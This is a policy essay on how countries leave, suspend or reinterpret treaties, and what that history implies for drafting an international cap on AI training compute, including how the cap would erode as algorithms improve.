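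Countries leave treaties more often than people usually assume. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the UN. Only 191 of those treaties had any withdrawals, with an average of about eight each. The total overstates how often countries abandoned a commitment, because some left an old convention only when they ratified its replacement.

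States can also leave a treaty or organization to change the rules for everyone. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to put pressure on their members, and later rejoined both. In the mid-1990s, the United States and the European Communities left the earlier world trade agreement and joined the new World Trade Organization, which forced developing countries to accept a broad package of new obligations. The leading AI powers could similarly leave a strict treaty together and found a looser one, without needing the votes to amend the first.

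### Six treaties that countries left or let expire

| Treaty | What it restricted | What happened | Time from notice to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers | Japan gave notice in December 1934 | Two years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | North Korea announced its exit in January 2003 | Three months under the treaty; one day by North Korea's count |
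| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | The United States gave notice in December 2001 | Six months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States gave notice in February 2019 | Six months |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | Five countries gave notice in mid-2025 | Six months |
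| New START, 2010 | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 | No notice needed |

The Washington Naval Treaty lasted 13 years and four months. According to the official record, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), it took effect on 17 August 1923, when the five powers deposited their ratifications. Its text set 31 December 1936 as the earliest end date. Accounts of its length differ, and Finke gives a minimum term of about 14 years in one sentence and 24 in the next. Notice from one country was enough to end the treaty for all five, and Japan gave it. Time reported that the world had long expected the decision. Within a year of the treaty's end, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000.

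Navies had outgrown the treaty well before Japan left it. The strictest limits applied to ships above 10,000 tons or with guns above eight inches, so the five powers competed to build cruisers just under both figures. The United States, Britain and Japan needed a second treaty in 1930 to limit those cruisers too.

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but it had an "extraordinary events" exit clause like the one in the MIRI draft. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty, arguing that it kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never entered into force.

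The INF Treaty's end involved an accusation of cheating, suspension and withdrawal. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. Both countries stayed in the treaty for almost five more years. In February 2019 the United States suspended its duties and gave notice that it would withdraw, and Russia suspended its duties in reply. Sixteen days after the treaty ended that August, the United States tested a type of missile the treaty had banned. It had never forbidden research on such missiles, and Congress had approved money for that research in 2017. A country leaving an AI treaty could similarly use its notice period to prepare data and code for a large training run, unless it first had to give up its chips, as the MIRI draft would require.

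In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty. Despite the legal dispute, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

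New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each. Its term was ten years, with one extension of up to five years allowed, and the two countries used that extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, alleging American violations, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States replied that the suspension had no legal basis. The limits expired on 5 February 2026 because the treaty allowed no second extension, and neither country had to withdraw from it or vote to repeal it.

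For 26 years after the landmine convention entered into force, no country left it. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between late June and late August 2025. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. Finland's parliament approved the exit by 157 votes to 18, so Finland could have left even if withdrawal had required a three-quarters majority. A long period without exits is therefore weak evidence that members will stay. An outsider's behaviour can lead several members to leave at once, and a training run by a country outside an AI treaty might have the same effect.

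A treaty can keep some duties in force after a country withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for another 20 years. An AI treaty could similarly require a former member to respect the training ceiling for several years. That duty would be harder to enforce, because investors can ask a tribunal to award them money, but nobody could easily make a nuclear power obey a ceiling it had rejected.

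A treaty that requires a particular state's ratification before it takes effect, as the nuclear test ban does, would presumably end if that state withdrew, according to a commentary on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cited by Helfer. An AI treaty that requires ratification by the United States and China should therefore state whether it continues for the other parties if either of them leaves.

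### Two-thirds of the Senate to join, one president to leave

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, but the US Constitution has no rule about leaving one. In December 1978, as part of recognising the government in Beijing, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to end it on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued Carter. A district judge ruled that he needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both chambers, but an appeals court reversed that decision.

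In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices thought the president and Congress should settle the matter. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case was premature because Congress had not formally opposed the withdrawal. No majority held that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress, but later presidents have acted as if they may. When 32 members of the House challenged the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a federal judge dismissed their case too.

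As a result, 34 senators can block the United States from joining an AI treaty, but even all 100 might be unable to stop a president from withdrawing. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO with a 2023 law that forbids the president to leave without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. That law is untested, and an earlier restriction failed. Congress had required 120 days' warning before any notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights. The Trump administration gave notice in 2020 without the warning, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional.

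Congress could better protect the training ceiling by also putting it in a statute. Leaving the treaty would not repeal the statute, so companies would still have to obey the ceiling until Congress changed the law.

Other countries give their legislatures more control over exit. The UK Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the European Union. A month later a South African court blocked the government's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court because parliament had not approved it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to join or leave important treaties, although in practice it follows the party leadership.

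### What happens to a fixed compute cap

Suppose better algorithms mean that each year developers need only 1/*g* as much compute as the year before to reach the same ability. If training runs are capped at size *C*, then after *t* years a run at the cap achieves what would take *C* × *g*^*t* today. To keep the same ability out of reach, the cap would have to fall to *C*/*g*^*t*.

If the work done per FLOP triples every year, then in five years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, would do what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. The limit would be 243 times looser without the legislature having amended it.

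| Efficiency gain each year | Factor after five years | What a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then be worth today | Cap that would keep ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | About 20 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 243 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²² |
| 5.3 times | About 4,100 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 6 times | 7,776 | 7.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

Nobody knows which row is right. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent range was five to 14 months, or factors of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Over five years, the total reduction differs about two-hundredfold between the two ends of that range.

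Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain, approximately, from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small models and added estimates for others, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as models get larger. If that pattern continues, a low cap would erode more slowly than the table suggests, because it would keep developers at the scale where new methods help least.

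But the rate could rise if AI systems take over more of the research. METR's November estimate suggested that their contribution was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. A training cap also leaves developers free to improve a finished model, such as by giving it better tools or more time to work on each question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that models trained at its ceiling will become more capable, "potentially much more", between the time of writing and the treaty's start.

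The same arithmetic gives a rough lifetime for a cap that nobody repeals. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, an invented figure, since nobody knows the true one. A cap of 10²⁵ would then leave a hundredfold margin. That margin would last nearly eight years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.8 each year, a little over four years at a factor of three, and about two and a half years at a factor of six. In all three cases, a two-thirds rule that could hold off repeal for eight years would outlast the cap's usefulness.

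### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

A numerical cap that is hard to change will erode as it goes out of date, but one that is easy to change offers little protection against a government that wants larger models. Drafters can avoid this problem by setting different rules for lowering the cap and raising it.

| Rule for changing the cap | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
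| Two-thirds to change it in either direction | The cap erodes | Keeping the limit as strict as it was takes 67 votes in 100 |
| Simple majority to lower it, two-thirds to raise it | The cap erodes | A narrow majority could lower it almost to zero, and 34 members could then keep it there |
| A scheduled cut each year, which two-thirds can cancel | The cap falls by a fixed factor | The factor may be wrong |
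| A yearly adjustment that follows measured efficiency | The cap follows the measurements | Developers have a reason to hide their improvements |

The model AI clause described earlier uses the second rule. It would be safer with a limit on the size of each cut, or with cuts that lapse after two years unless the legislature renews them. Otherwise, one bad year for AI could leave a country with a ban that most of its legislators later regretted. The rule also relies on the majority acting every year, against the wishes of companies that complied with the old cap and would have to shrink their next training run.

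A scheduled cut makes delay favour the limit, because the cap becomes stricter if the legislature does nothing, and the companies need a two-thirds vote to stop the cut. But a schedule based on threefold annual gains would be badly wrong if the true rate were different. After five years, the cap would in effect be 32 times looser than intended if gains were sixfold, and more than seven times stricter if they were twofold.

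Adjusting the cap to follow the measurements would correct such errors, but someone has to take the measurements. An agency could train a standard model each year with the best published methods and record how much compute that took. Companies would then have less reason to publish, because each published improvement would lower the cap for everyone, including the company that made it. The agency would therefore need access to their unpublished methods. Given Gundlach and colleagues' results, it would also have to measure at a scale close to the cap.

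There are precedents for one-way rules, which allow a limit to be tightened but not loosened. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the controls on a listed chemical. The majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others, and the decision binds every member, even those that voted against it. American law forbids the Department of Energy from weakening an efficiency standard for household appliances. In 2004 a federal appeals court used that rule to stop the Bush administration from loosening a standard for air conditioners. The rule does not bind Congress, which in 2025 cancelled a new standard for tankless gas water heaters by a simple majority.

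The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the Parliament or the member states object. That avoids a slow legislative process, but it also lets the Commission raise the threshold as well as lower it.

All the rules that lower the cap eventually become hard to enforce. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and did useful work 40 per cent of the time, 16 chips would need about 50 years to reach a cap of 10²⁵ operations. If the cap were cut threefold every year, it would fall to 4 × 10²² after five years, and the same chips could exceed it in about two and a half months. With sixfold cuts, they could exceed it in little more than two days. A falling cap therefore gains time but does not last indefinitely, because inspectors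 would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

### New readings of an old text

A government that can't change a rule may claim that the rule means something else. The ABM Treaty barred the development and testing of space-based defences, and earlier US administrations had read that ban as covering new technologies, such as lasers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test space-based defences that used such technologies. The treaty survived this reinterpretation largely because Congress controlled the budget and withheld money for tests that would break the traditional reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

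A compute cap can be avoided in the same way, because it depends on what counts as one training run. A company could train a model in four stages of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and claim that every stage stayed under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the finished model took 3.6 × 10²⁵. The AI Act closes this gap by counting the cumulative compute used to train a model. A treaty could do the same and include the compute used to train any earlier model that the new one builds on.

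### Laws that nobody enforces

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned in the United States. The law was part of a package that passed the House 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18, more than two-thirds in each. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. The law took effect two days later, and the day after that President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He extended the order repeatedly until a deal over TikTok's American business closed in January 2026.

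The US law requiring TikTok's sale allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, if a sale was already under way. App stores risked fines of up to $5,000 for each user, yet Apple and Google restored TikTok within a month, after the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties. The president made the law ineffective for a year without a vote in Congress, though repealing it would have required votes in both chambers.

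An AI company might be more cautious about relying on such an assurance. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so executives who broke a ban under a friendly president could face trial under the next one, unless the first had pardoned them. If residents could sue to enforce a limit, as the model AI clause allows, the limit would depend less on the executive.

### Suspension in an emergency

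Under the landmine convention, a country at war when its notice period ends cannot complete its withdrawal until the war is over. Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, therefore could not leave as Finland and Poland did. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no suspension clause, and several members objected that it does not allow suspension. The drafters had barred exit when a country would most want it, so Ukraine had to either obey the ban during an invasion or find another way out.

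Treaties with an emergency clause avoid that problem, but governments may abuse the clause. Helfer describes research, covering 1976 to 2007, on how countries suspended rights under human rights treaties. The countries most likely to suspend rights formally were stable democracies with strong courts, and they usually reported which rights they had suspended and for how long. Governments in countries with weak courts generally gave less information when they invoked the clause and kept the suspension in place for years. Another study found that autocracies, but not democracies, violated more rights during declared emergencies.

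An AI treaty could let a member suspend its obligations for, say, 60 days, provided that inspectors stayed in the country's data centres and reported the size of every training run. A government that meant to finish training a frontier model would probably have to ask for an extension or expel the inspectors, and either would give the other members some warning.
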